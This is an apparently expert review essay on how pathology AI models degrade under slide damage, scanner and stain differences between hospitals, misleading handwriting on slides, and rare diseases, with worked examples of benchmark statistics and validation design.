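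The next table breaks down Quilt's results on NCT7K, a set of bowel tissue patches, by type of damage. The last column gives Quilt's accuracy with LATTE, a correction method described below.

| Damage | Quilt, % | Quilt with LATTE, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| Stain, light | 46.8 | 65.3 |
| Stain, heavy | 35.7 | 67.0 |
| Dust | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| Air bubble | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| Poor focus | 53.4 | 64.5 |
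| Motion blur | 34.3 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 26.8 | 69.7 |
| Shot noise | 21.6 | 67.4 |
| Brightness | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Contrast | 22.6 | 44.8 |
| Average of the ten | 40.4 | 61.8 |

### How realistic is the damage?

Noori and colleagues say that noise and illumination changes are less common in histopathology and that they included them to make the test harder. The settings are also extreme. The contrast change, for example, shrinks the differences between pixels to 5% of their original size. If these four types of damage are excluded, Quilt's average on NCT7K is 48.3%, and its loss falls from 20.4 points to 12.6.

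Even that figure is probably too high for routine work, because the blur settings are also severe and a technician would probably rescan many such slides. Only the stain change comes in two strengths, so the experiment can't show when other damage begins to reduce accuracy. It also leaves out folds, pen marks and compression.

The result for the light stain change worries me most. The change alters each dye only slightly, and no laboratory would reject a slide for it, yet Quilt lost 14 points. Stain and scanner differences between hospitals can be larger than this change.

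The air bubble raised Quilt's accuracy by 3 points. Noori and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen bubbles during training. Other studies have found similarly odd results, such as a model that detected brain tumours better after researchers cropped the scans. I would therefore not conclude that bubbles are harmless.

### Evidence from finer steps and real defects

*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) increased the damage in much smaller steps. It tested an image-only prostate cancer model on six sets of 120,000 patches, all of which the model had classified correctly. At the two lowest levels of blur, which pathologists would still tolerate, the model misclassified 0.7% and 4.95% of the tumour patches as benign. Accuracy fell further as blur increased.

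JPEG compression did much less harm. Scanners commonly save images at a JPEG quality of about 80%, and the model's F1 score stayed above 0.95 down to a quality of 15%. Threads lying across the tissue did more harm than compression, reducing the score to as low as 0.92.

Some of the smaller losses may have little to do with defects. Every patch was classified correctly at first, so any change could only lower the score, and rotating the patches lowered F1 to about 0.98. The loss from greasy fingerprints was similar. The blur result is harder to explain this way, since the errors increased steadily and were mainly missed tumours.

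A tumour usually covers many patches, so missing 5% of patches doesn't mean missing 5% of cancers. But when the group examined the patches whose classification changed from tumour to benign under a somewhat stronger blur, many contained a single tumour gland or less, and others showed tumours that closely resemble normal tissue. Pathologists are also most likely to overlook these cancers.

Weng and colleagues studied the opposite error, false alarms, in selected regions of benign tissue. Defects led one image-only model to report tumour in 7 of 33 bowel regions and another in 18 of 105 lung regions. All 25 false alarms disappeared when software masked the defects first. Few comparable measurements exist for pathology assistants.

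### Do models notice that an image is unreadable?

The best evidence on whether vision-language models respond to an unreadable image as a pathologist would, by asking for another, comes from other kinds of medical image. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and the contrastive model BiomedCLIP on brain scans, eye scans and chest X-rays. The researchers added weak defects that left the images readable and strong ones meant to make them unreadable.

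Weak defects caused a relative drop in accuracy of 3% to 10%, depending on the image type. The models flagged only 12% to 19% of images with strong defects. Those averages include rotated images, which some people would still consider readable, but the models also missed many images that were plainly spoiled.

In one test on brain scans, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of the spoiled images when it could answer freely, but only 5% when it had to fill in a fixed template. Hospital software often needs fixed fields, so templates should include an option for "image not readable". The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

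### Adapting the model to the images

Test-time adaptation tries to recover the lost accuracy by adjusting the model to the images it receives, without knowing the right answers. LATTE, the method that Noori and colleagues propose, works on a batch of 128 images at a time:

1. The model classifies every image in the batch as usual.
2. For each pair of images, the software measures how similar the images are and how similar the texts of their predicted labels are. It combines the two into a target for how the predictions should relate to each other.
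3. It adjusts a small part of the image encoder, ten times over, to bring the predictions closer to the target. It does this for 25 wordings of the labels at once and averages the results.

If one image looks like a group of others but has a different label, the adjustment tends to pull its label towards theirs.

With LATTE, average accuracy on damaged images rose to 61.8% for Quilt, 70.3% for PathGen and 68.3% for CONCH. PathGen and CONCH then did about as well on damaged images as they had on clean images without LATTE. But LATTE also raised accuracy on clean images, to 71.7%, 79.4% and 80.2% respectively, so each model was still 9 to 12 points less accurate on damaged images.

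On NCT7K, the adapted model scored as well on images with heavy Gaussian noise as on undamaged ones. The noisy images evidently kept enough information to tell these broad tissue types apart, but that may not be true for a diagnosis that depends on the texture of nuclei.

Adaptation can also make a model worse. TENT, an older method that makes a model more confident in its own predictions, lowered Quilt's average accuracy on the damaged NCT7K patches from 40.4% to 30.2%. LATTE also lowered Quilt's accuracy on clean kidney patches, from 49.8% to 46.1%. Hospital staff would not see such a drop, because they would have no correct answers to compare the predictions with.

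A model that changes during use is also hard to validate. Even if the software resets the model after every batch, one patient's answer can depend on which other patients' images are in the batch. If nearly all the images in a batch show the same disease, the model might lean towards that diagnosis for the rare exception. A laboratory using adaptation would have to test the whole procedure on batches like its own, and keep a record of each batch so it can reproduce an answer later.

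### Writing on the slide

Pathologists sometimes write on slides, for example to mark the tumour for genetic tests or to label a teaching case. General-purpose models can read this writing, and they rely on it too much. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models* describes a 2025 *NEJM AI* study in which researchers added handwritten labels and watermarks to pathology images and tested GPT-4o and Claude models on them. The models were almost always right when the text was right, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when it was wrong or misleading.

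This is a reliability fault even if nobody intends to mislead the model. A label from an earlier, mistaken diagnosis could make the model repeat the mistake, and the pathologist might take the agreement as confirmation. Correct labels are also a problem, because they inflate test scores on archived slides.

The study covered only commercial models without specialised pathology training. The researchers presume that specialised models are less susceptible, but they didn't test this. Many of the training images in Quilt-1M also have text on them. The simplest protection is to remove the writing. For *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, Hellmann, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) manually cropped barcodes and handwriting out of their scans. Cropping works for a label at the edge of the glass but not for ink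 on top of the tissue.

### Quality-control software

Checking every scan by eye takes more staff than most laboratories have, so several groups have automated it. One tool, GrandQC, first finds the tissue at low magnification and then marks folds, bubbles, dark spots, pen marks and out-of-focus areas. On 318 test slides, its outline of the defect-free tissue had a Dice score of 0.92 to 0.94, which measures overlap with a human-drawn outline (1 is a perfect match). It sometimes labels the dark pigment of a melanoma as an air bubble, which could exclude the tumour from analysis.

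Scores like this are less precise than they look. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that studies of defect detection usually do not report margins of error, and says that the second decimal place cannot be interpreted.

GrandQC took a median of 24 seconds per slide at the laboratory in Coimbra. It found defects on more than 10% of the tissue in 67 of the 544 slides (12.3%), but only one slide needed a new scan. The 10% limit came from the spread of the same day's results, so a slide above it is unusual but may still be usable. The study didn't run a diagnostic model, so it can't show how many of the 67 slides would have caused errors.

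Leica's Aperio iQC DX software is now commercially available in the United States, where the FDA (2026) cleared it on 7 August. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software detects poor focus, striping, missing or cut-off tissue, air bubbles and pen marks. The summary doesn't list folds, dust or stain problems. A person decides whether to accept each image, and the algorithm doesn't change during use.

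On one of Leica's scanners, the software detected 93.7% of the out-of-focus slides and correctly passed 98.4% of the others. About a quarter of the slides in that test were out of focus. If only 1 in 100 were, as might be the case in a well-run laboratory, about 38% of the alarms would be correct. That is acceptable if a technician needs only a few seconds to dismiss a false alarm.

### What rejecting bad images costs

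Software can mask a defect, but masking doesn't restore the tissue underneath. If a small tumour lies under a fold, a model that skips the fold may classify the slide as tumour-free. Weng and colleagues therefore suggest that a large masked area should prompt a pathologist to look again.

Replacing the image also has drawbacks. A new scan can fix poor focus, but if there is an air bubble, a technician has to repair the glass slide before rescanning it. A fold may require a new slice of tissue, and a biopsy may have little left to cut.

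Strict rejection also discards a lot of usable tissue. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an image-only model to recognise lung cancer under several quality-control rules. Excluding every patch with any predicted defect removed about 43% of the candidates and changed the results only slightly. However, they trained on the same number of patches under every rule, so the comparison doesn't measure any benefit from training on more patches. The main test patches also had no detected defects, so those tests can't show whether training on defective patches helps a model cope with defects.

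In a second experiment, on CAMELYON16, the model could use only 4,000 patches per slide. Choosing them with a rule that avoided empty glass, instead of at random, raised the AUROC from 0.758 to 0.839, largely because more of the patches contained tissue. Parreño Centeno and colleagues conclude that the right rule depends on the task.

When a laboratory rejects poor-quality slides, the model's accuracy figure also covers only the slides that remain. If the laboratory excludes 12% of its slides and the model is right on 90% of the rest, the model has correctly diagnosed 79% of all slides. REG 2025, for example, excluded faulty slides, so its scores apply only to laboratories that do the same.

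### A paired test

A hospital can measure how much accuracy a model loses on its own slides by testing it on the same cases twice, once with clean images and once with degraded ones. Real defects make the best test. A technician can rescan the same glass slide slightly out of focus or deliberately fold a spare tissue slice, much as a technician produced the defects for GrandQC's test slides. Simulated damage is useful for adding intermediate levels of severity.

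Using the same cases also makes the result more precise. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 clean slides right. On the degraded versions, it gets 16 of those 180 wrong but gets 4 of the other 20 right, for a total of 168. Accuracy falls by 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. With 200 different cases in each group, the margin would be nearly 7 points, and the same loss could be due to chance.

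The test needs several levels of severity for each defect, and pathologists who don't know the model's answers should judge which versions they could still diagnose. On those versions, the model should give the same diagnosis as it did without the defect. On the others, it should abstain (give no diagnosis) and pass the case to a person.

The hospital should report accuracy and the abstention rate together, at every level. Suppose two models each receive 100 slightly blurred but readable slides. The first answers all of them and gets 80 right. The second abstains on 40 and gets 57 of the remaining 60 right. The second model's accuracy is 95%, and it makes 3 mistakes instead of 20, but it gives 23 fewer correct diagnoses. The first model might be more useful for drafting reports that a pathologist will check, but the second is safer for releasing cases without review.

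A model that does not use the slide would lose no accuracy in such a test, so Zhang and colleagues did not treat stable scores under blur as evidence of robustness. The hospital should therefore add the wrong-slide test described earlier.

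## Does performance carry over to another hospital?

A model that does well at one hospital can do much worse at another. One reason is the site signature, the traces that a hospital's staining, scanning and handling leave in its images. All 20 image encoders in the main comparison pick up these traces, and classifiers built on such encoders make more mistakes if most training cases of a disease came from one hospital. In 2026 several groups found ways to weaken the effect, but scores on ordinary tasks have risen much less than robustness scores.

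Hospitals also differ in ways unrelated to stains or scanners. For example, HistoGPT's reports got much lower grades at Radboud than for basal cell carcinomas at the Mayo Clinic. Staining may have contributed, but so may the mix of tumour subtypes and the choice of graders. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model relied on the site signature, so most research on the question uses controlled experiments.

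### How a site signature becomes a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on slides from two hospitals. Hospital A is a cancer centre whose slides look slightly purple, and Hospital B is a general hospital with pinker slides.

| Training slides | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (purple) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Hospital B (pink) | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A program that ignores the tissue and calls every purple slide cancer and every pink slide benign gets 180 of the 200 slides right, or 90%. It will also score about 90% on a random sample of these slides that the developer sets aside as a test. But it misses all 10 cancers at Hospital B and raises a false alarm on all 10 benign cases at Hospital A. At a third hospital with purple slides, it would call every slide cancer.

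Researchers often measure how closely hospital and diagnosis coincide with Cramér's V. It is 0 if there is no association and 1 if each hospital supplies only one diagnosis. Every row and column in this table adds up to 100, so the formula is simple:

V = (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / (100 × 100) = 0.8

A real classifier also learns from the tissue, so the colour probably matters most when the tissue is hard to interpret. But colour can also override clear evidence. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a model that confidently classified a plainly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

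### Splits that keep hospitals apart

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, showed that site signatures in TCGA can make models look more accurate than they are. They proposed putting all of a hospital's slides in either the training set or the test set. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Virginia split their data this way for their October 2026 tests of image encoders, but many public benchmarks still have slides from the same institutions in both sets.

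Splitting the data by hospital can expose a shortcut, but it doesn't stop a model from learning one. The test is also weak if the hospitals share equipment. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted the features that the encoder Phikon-v2 extracts from lymph-node patches from five Dutch centres. Patches from the three centres that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster. The other two centres each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clusters. Holding out one of the first three centres would test the model on new patients but not on a new type of scanner.

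### The robustness index, step by step

The robustness index measures whether an encoder's features group patches by disease or by hospital. The current version belongs to PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. The calculation has four steps:

1. The encoder turns every patch into features.
2. For each patch, software finds the patches from other slides with the most similar features. These are its neighbours.
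3. It counts the neighbours with the same disease class from another hospital (SO) and those with a different class from the same hospital (OS). It ignores neighbours that match on both or on neither, because they don't show whether disease or hospital brought the patches together.
4. It adds up the counts over all patches and calculates SO / (SO + OS).

Suppose the neighbours include 60 of the same class from other hospitals and 40 of another class from the same hospital. The index is 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60. A score of 1 means that all of these neighbours share only the disease class, 0 means that they all share only the hospital, and 0.5 means that the two groups are the same size.

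*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) used an earlier index with the same name but a different scale. It divides the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital, so those 100 neighbours would score 60 / 40 = 1.5. Unlike the PathoROB index, it also counts neighbours that match on both class and hospital. Adding 100 of these lowers it to 160 / 140, or about 1.14, while the PathoROB index stays at 0.60.

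The older index, from January 2025, has no upper limit, and a tie scores 1 instead of the 0.5 it scores on PathoROB. A score of 0.8 is therefore poor on the older index and fairly good on PathoROB. The encoder Virchow2 scored 1.2 on the older index, the only one of ten models above 1, and averages about 0.86 on PathoROB. The older index also always uses the 50 nearest neighbours, whereas PathoROB sets the number for each dataset according to how well neighbours predict the disease class.

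### What PathoROB found

The final version of the PathoROB study, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, covers 20 encoders. According to BIFOLD, the benchmark has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes. The encoders' features predicted which hospital a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that scores in PathoROB's 2025 preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

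Some of PathoROB's developers work at Aignostics, a company that uses the benchmark to promote its own encoder. But the data and code are public, and other groups have reproduced the general pattern.

One such group, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), also found a weakness in the index. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, they point out that the index counts a patch only if its nearest neighbours include at least one SO or OS patch. On PathoROB's lymph-node data, only 10% to 46% of patches meet this condition, depending on the encoder, so the index compares encoders on different patches.

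Their alternative gives every patch a score:

margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) / (distance to OS + distance to SO)

Each distance is the average distance to the five nearest patches of that kind. If the OS patches are 0.3 away and the SO patches are 0.2 away, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that a patch is closer to patches of the wrong class from its own hospital than to patches of the right class from elsewhere.

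These are some of the results on the lymph-node data, which come from two hospitals:

| Encoder | Trained with text | PathoROB index | Hospital identified, % | Patches with a margin of 0 or less, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | No | 0.81 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
| CONCHv1.5 | Yes | 0.77 | 91.3 | 17.4 |
| CONCH | Yes | 0.66 | 95.4 | 22.5 |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | No | 0.56 | 91.2 | 34.5 |
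| UNI2-h | No | 0.52 | 98.6 | 37.0 |
| MUSK | Yes | 0.37 | 98.3 | 40.3 |
| UNI | No | 0.11 | 99.9 | 65.1 |
| Phikon-v2 | No | 0.02 | 99.9 | 93.2 |

All of these encoders can tell tumour from normal tissue, with accuracies from 92% to 99%. They differ in how much the source hospital, relative to the disease, affects how they represent a patch. On this measure, UNI scores far below DINOv2-B, which was never trained on tissue. Even with Virchow2, the hospital outweighs the disease for about one patch in eight.

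### Does training with language help?

BIFOLD reports that vision-language models were among the best in PathoROB. In the table, this is true of CONCH and CONCHv1.5 but not MUSK. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) found that CONCH and KEEP, both trained with text, encoded the hospital less strongly than four image-only encoders.

Text may help because captions describe the disease and rarely the stain. The benefit could also come from the variety of CONCH's training images, which were taken from articles and teaching material and so probably come from many laboratories. These comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

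General-purpose models may have an advantage here. In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) showed models a reference patch and two candidates, one of the same tissue class but from another slide or hospital, and one of a different class but from the same source as the reference. The model had to pick the candidate more similar to the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

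On one set of breast slides, the best general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, scored 57% and the best pathology encoders 46%. On another, the figures were 46% and 23%, both worse than guessing. The prompt told the general-purpose models to ignore differences in staining, but encoders can't be given that instruction. The group reports the same pattern between hospitals.

### From the encoder to the assistant

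Most assistants for whole slides keep their image encoder frozen, so training the assistant can't remove the site signature from the features. If most training slides with a given diagnosis came from one hospital, the language model can learn to produce that diagnosis when it receives that hospital's signature. The resulting text might describe convincing tissue findings without mentioning the stain.

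The choice of encoder therefore matters to anyone buying an assistant. SlideChat uses features from CONCH, while PathChat was built on UNI, which scores much lower than CONCH in the table. This doesn't prove that PathChat is less robust, because its developers adjusted the encoder during training. Finding out would require testing the finished assistant on slides from several hospitals.

### Does the bias reach slide-level results?

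A slide has thousands of patches, so errors on single patches might cancel out. Carretero and colleagues tested this with six encoders on four two-way diagnostic tasks, each with slides from two hospitals. They raised the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training set (Cramér's V) from 0 to 1 without changing the number of slides. In the test set, hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated.

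Accuracy fell as V rose across models and datasets, so the errors don't cancel out. CONCH did best, with a balanced accuracy of 85.0% averaged over the range of V and the four tasks, compared with 67% to 76% for the other encoders when paired with the same slide classifier. KEEP held up well on TCGA breast cancers but averaged only 54.8% on CAMELYON16, lower than any other encoder with that classifier. A low average can reflect poor accuracy even at the lowest V, as well as a drop as V rises.

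Using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, Grisi and colleagues found a similar problem in encoders that produce one set of features for the whole slide. As V rose, TITAN lost an average of 18.9% of its above-chance accuracy and PRISM lost 7.8%. Both encoders were trained with text.

These experiments exaggerate the problem by design, since few real training sets have a V of 1. But de Jong and colleagues found the same kind of error without creating any such association. They examined patches that a simple classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type and checked where the misleading training patches came from. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading patch came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

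### Repairs

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes retraining the encoder on images of the same tissue made with 13 stains and seven scanners. The encoder receives a patch and has to find the same spot among 900 patches that differ from it in stain, scanner or both. All 900 share one stain and one scanner, so the encoder can't use colour to identify the match.

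The method raised the PathoROB index of all seven image-only encoders tested, by 0.048 for Virchow2 and up to 0.366 for Phikon-v2. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. But the encoders also got better at matching tissue under stains and scanners not used in training, although calibration got worse for several.

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv retrained ten encoders and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's features for the Dutch lymph-node patches clustered by centre before retraining, but afterwards they clustered by whether the tissue was tumour or normal, even though the retraining had used no data from those centres. The paper doesn't explain how the retraining works, so other groups can't reproduce it.

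In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) left eight encoders unchanged and trained only the classifier on top, adding two penalties called robustness losses. One penalty grows when patches of the same tissue from two scanners have different features inside the classifier, and the other grows when the two scans get different final scores. Developers need paired scans for training, but the finished classifier works on a single scan.

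The study used 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients with bowel cancer. The main test compared predictions for each patient when the same section was scanned on up to five scanners, or when a second laboratory prepared another section. Without the penalties, pairs of images from one patient got the same classification 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the encoder. With them, agreement was above 95% for six of the eight encoders.

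Later components can't remove a confounding signal from the features, but this result shows that a classifier can learn to give it little weight. The tasks were predicting survival and spread to lymph nodes, which are harder to read from a slide than most diagnoses, so a diagnostic classifier might rely less on the scanner to begin with. The experiments didn't include an assistant that writes text.

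ComBat, a statistical method from genetics, corrects features after a model has extracted them. It estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the features, then reverses those changes. Carretero and colleagues found that ComBat lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups. It often helped on CAMELYON16 but nearly always hurt on TCGA breast cancers, perhaps because it also removed some information about the disease.

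*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of seven models on soft-tissue tumours, found that adding a few slides with varied stains to the training set improved robustness. This may be the easiest option for a laboratory that can restain its own material.

### Has a better index meant fewer diagnostic errors?

In experiments with a built-in shortcut, Grisi and colleagues found that their margin correlated strongly with how well a classifier resisted the shortcut, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 across 20 encoders. The PathoROB index correlated about as strongly. The correlation for the margin was weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

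The benefit is much smaller on ordinary tasks. Waiv's retraining raised the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6. Many of these tasks involve predicting mutations or survival rather than a diagnosis. Before retraining, GenBio-PathFM had the highest index of the ten encoders (0.886) but the second-lowest slide-level average (54.0). The tasks weren't designed to test transfer between hospitals, so their scores may understate the value of a robust encoder.

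A small study by Ebbert and Della Corte also supports this. They trained classifiers to grade prostate cancer on patches from eight slides and tested them on a ninth. Virchow2 and Phikon-v2, which were at opposite ends of the January 2025 index, both got 47.2% of patches right. With only nine slides, all from one hospital, the study provides little evidence about transfer between hospitals, but it shows that a high index doesn't guarantee accurate grading.

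None of these studies measured whether a higher index leads to fewer missed cancers in a working hospital. A low index is a good reason to reject an encoder or test it more carefully. An encoder with a high index still needs external validation, which means testing on patients from institutions that supplied no training data.

### What external validation should include

Zhang and colleagues at Virginia call for testing at multiple sites but don't say how many. If a model fails badly at one hospital in five, a test at three randomly chosen hospitals has a 51% chance of missing the problem (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With ten hospitals the chance is 11%, and it takes 14 to get below 5%. Most of the experiments above compare two to five hospitals at a time, which is enough to show a problem but too few to rule one out. A tool intended for a single network of six hospitals could be tested at all six.

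Each hospital should supply enough cases both with and without the disease. If Hospital A supplies only cancers and Hospital B only benign cases, the purple-slide program scores 100%. With 100 cancers per hospital, a sensitivity of 96% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, which trained models on TCGA and tested them on outside patients, accepted tasks with as few as ten cases per category. With ten cases, one more error changes sensitivity by 10 percentage points.

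Comparing hospitals mixes the effects of scanners, stains and patients. Scanning the same glass slides on every scanner model the system is intended for isolates the scanner's effect, and staining spare sections in a second laboratory tests the effect of preparation. Henriksen and colleagues did both, and their test included scanners they hadn't used in training. The developer should report how often each patient's diagnosis changes, because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Calibration also needs checking on each scanner. The contrastive fine-tuning paper cites a study in which calibration shifted between scanners even though the AUROC barely changed.

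The developer should fix the model version, prompt and decision threshold before the test begins. If the system uses a correction such as ComBat, the test has to include that correction and any images it needs from the new hospital.

**Results for each site.** Suppose five hospitals each supply 100 cancers, and a model finds 96 at four of them and 76 at the fifth. Its pooled sensitivity is 92%, which hides the fact that the fifth hospital would miss about one cancer in four. For each site, the developer should report:

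- the number of patients and slides with each diagnosis
- the scanner model and staining method
- sensitivity and specificity, with margins of error
- the number of slides that the laboratory excluded or the model declined to answer
- who set the reference standard, and whether the same pathologists re-read a sample from every site

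## How do the models fail on rare diseases and unusual tissue?

Even a test at ten hospitals reveals little about how well a model diagnoses a disease that each hospital sees once a year. Models tend to mistake rare diseases for more common ones. HiPath, the model with the clearest published figures, got 70.2% of common terms right but only 2.6% of rare ones. Together, rare cancers make up 20% to 25% of all malignancies and over 70% of those in children, according to *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

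An error on an unfamiliar slide can have four different causes:

| What is on the slide | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A rare disease, with few training examples | An uncommon type of carcinoma | The model names a common disease that looks similar |
| A disease missing from the list of answers | A lymphoma, when the list has only two lung cancers | The model picks one of the listed diseases, sometimes with high confidence |
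| An unusual form of a common disease | A tumour whose glands look almost normal | The model calls it benign or names another disease |
| Tissue that doesn't belong there | A fragment of bladder on a prostate slide | The model treats it as the patient's own tissue |

### Common and rare terms in HiPath

In *HiPath*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their own model on 749,000 cases from three Chinese hospitals. HiPath takes images that a pathologist has selected and fills in the blanks in a report template, such as diagnosis and grade, from a list of 304 terms.

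| Terms | Share of blanks, % | Exactly right, % |
|---|---|---|
| Most common tenth | 90.8 | 70.2 |
| Middle group (109 terms) | About 9 | 44.4 |
| Rare (136 terms) | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The rare terms account for only about 220 of the test's 109,523 blanks, and HiPath filled in about 6 of those 220 correctly. Getting them all right would have raised its overall accuracy of 68.9% by just 0.2 percentage points. The table omits the rarest diseases because the list includes only terms that occurred at least ten times.

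HiPath often labeled rare carcinomas "adenocarcinoma", the dominant category. Yuan and colleagues attribute such errors to visual similarity, not to a shortage of examples. They tried three ways of giving rare terms more weight in training, which raised accuracy on those terms by only 0.8 points and lowered it by 2 to 5 points on common ones. But extra weight adds no new examples, so the experiment didn't test whether training on more patients would help.

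These mistakes barely affect HiPath's reported safety rate of 97.3%. An answer counts as safe unless it crosses a dangerous boundary, such as the one between benign and malignant. Mistaking one carcinoma for another therefore counts as safe, although the two may need different treatment.

### Thirty types of brain tumour

Zhang and colleagues at the University of Virginia found that few developers report results on rare diseases. One of the figures they cite is a balanced accuracy of 0.745 for MR-PLIP, a contrastive model, on 30 types of brain tumour from a public collection called EBRAINS. The model's developers ran this test themselves. According to Albastaki, Sohail and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Resolution Pathology-Language Pre-training Model with Text-Guided Visual Representation*, the figure comes from a classifier that they trained on labelled slides of these same tumours. Without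 that training, the results were much lower. These are weighted F1 scores from their comparison:

| Model | Text prompts only | With a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MR-PLIP | 0.398 | 0.763 |
| CONCH | 0.359 | 0.717 |
| QuiltNet | 0.286 | 0.666 |

The right-hand column shows what a hospital could achieve if it had labelled examples of each tumour. The left-hand column is a better guide to how the models would perform on a disease for which nobody has collected examples.

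KEEP, the contrastive model built around a structured list of diseases, reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.456 on 30 EBRAINS tumor types without training on them, compared with 0.033 for guessing. Zhou and colleagues, who developed KEEP, report that it did well on schwannoma and lipoma but confused glioblastomas with and without a mutation in the IDH gene. These errors are partly due to the slides rather than the model, because the mutation has no well-defined appearance under the microscope.

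The EBRAINS dataset has 128 types of tumour. The tests of CONCH and, later, KEEP used only 30 types with enough slides to measure performance, so they left out the rarest.

### Childhood tumours

The evidence on children comes almost entirely from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. The 816 slides in the KEEP study cover three cancers: neuroblastoma, hepatoblastoma (a liver tumour) and medulloblastoma (a brain tumour). KEEP distinguished the subtypes of the first two better than the other models did. On medulloblastoma, every model put most slides into a single subtype. Plain accuracy would hide that failure, because always answering "classic" would be right for 197 of the 238 medulloblastoma slides (83%) but miss all 41 of the other two subtypes.

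He and colleagues added nephroblastoma, a kidney tumour, and tested whether a few labelled slides would help. Their method, PathPT, first has the contrastive model label every patch. PathPT then keeps the patches labelled either as normal or as the slide's known diagnosis, and uses them to adjust the text prompts and the way the model combines patches. This works only if the model can already recognise the tumour to some extent. PathPT did poorly with PLIP, which often can't.

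With one training slide per subtype, the best system averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.442 across the four childhood cancers, compared with about 0.28 for guessing. Five slides raised the average to 0.543, and ten raised it only to 0.551. The gain levelled off partly because several subtypes had no more than five different training slides, so their sets of ten included repeats. The research group overlaps with KEEP's developers and used the same hospital, so its results are not independent confirmation.

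### When the disease isn't on the list

Like a contrastive model, HiPath assigns the nearest of its 304 terms to a case that none of them fits, instead of rejecting the case. Judging by SlideChat's results, adding "none of the above" to the list may not help.

Confidence scores often fail to reveal the problem. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, cite an experiment with an image-only classifier designed to distinguish two types of lung cancer and estimate its own uncertainty. When its developers showed it slides of cancers from outside the lung, it still classified 21.5% of them as one of the two lung cancers with high confidence.

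Developers can measure this error without collecting rare cases by removing a common disease from the list, showing the model slides of that disease, and counting how often the model confidently names something else.

### Unusual forms of common diseases

A model trained on thousands of cases of a cancer may still miss a form that lacks the usual features, such as the tumours in the blur experiment that resembled normal tissue.

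Test sets usually label a slide with the disease but not its form, so the results don't show these misses separately. Suppose 5% of the cases of a common cancer have an unusual form. If a model finds 98% of the typical cases but only half of the unusual ones, its overall sensitivity is still 95.6%. To reveal the gap, pathologists would have to label the form of each case before the test.

### Tissue from somewhere else

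Fragments of one patient's tissue sometimes end up on another patient's slide, for example from a poorly cleaned tool or water bath. Pathologists call some of these fragments floaters. Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, 'mistakes can happen'* estimates that a pathologist who reads 80 to 100 slides a day will see two or three with foreign tissue. Pathologists learn early in their training to recognise and ignore it.

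In *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023) tested whether tissue contamination affects models' output. They built four image-only models, three for the placenta and one for prostate cancer. To simulate contamination, they added features from random patches of another tissue's slide to the features from the patient's slide. At 1% contamination, the model received one foreign patch for every 100 of the patient's own. The patient's patches were unchanged, so no diagnostic information was lost.

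| Task | Tissue added | Result before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Detect decidual arteriopathy | Prostate, 1% | Balanced accuracy 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Estimate the length of pregnancy | Bladder, 30% | Average error 1.66 → 6.87 weeks |
| Classify placental lesions | Blood, 20% | Cases wrongly called a clot 4 → 26.5 |
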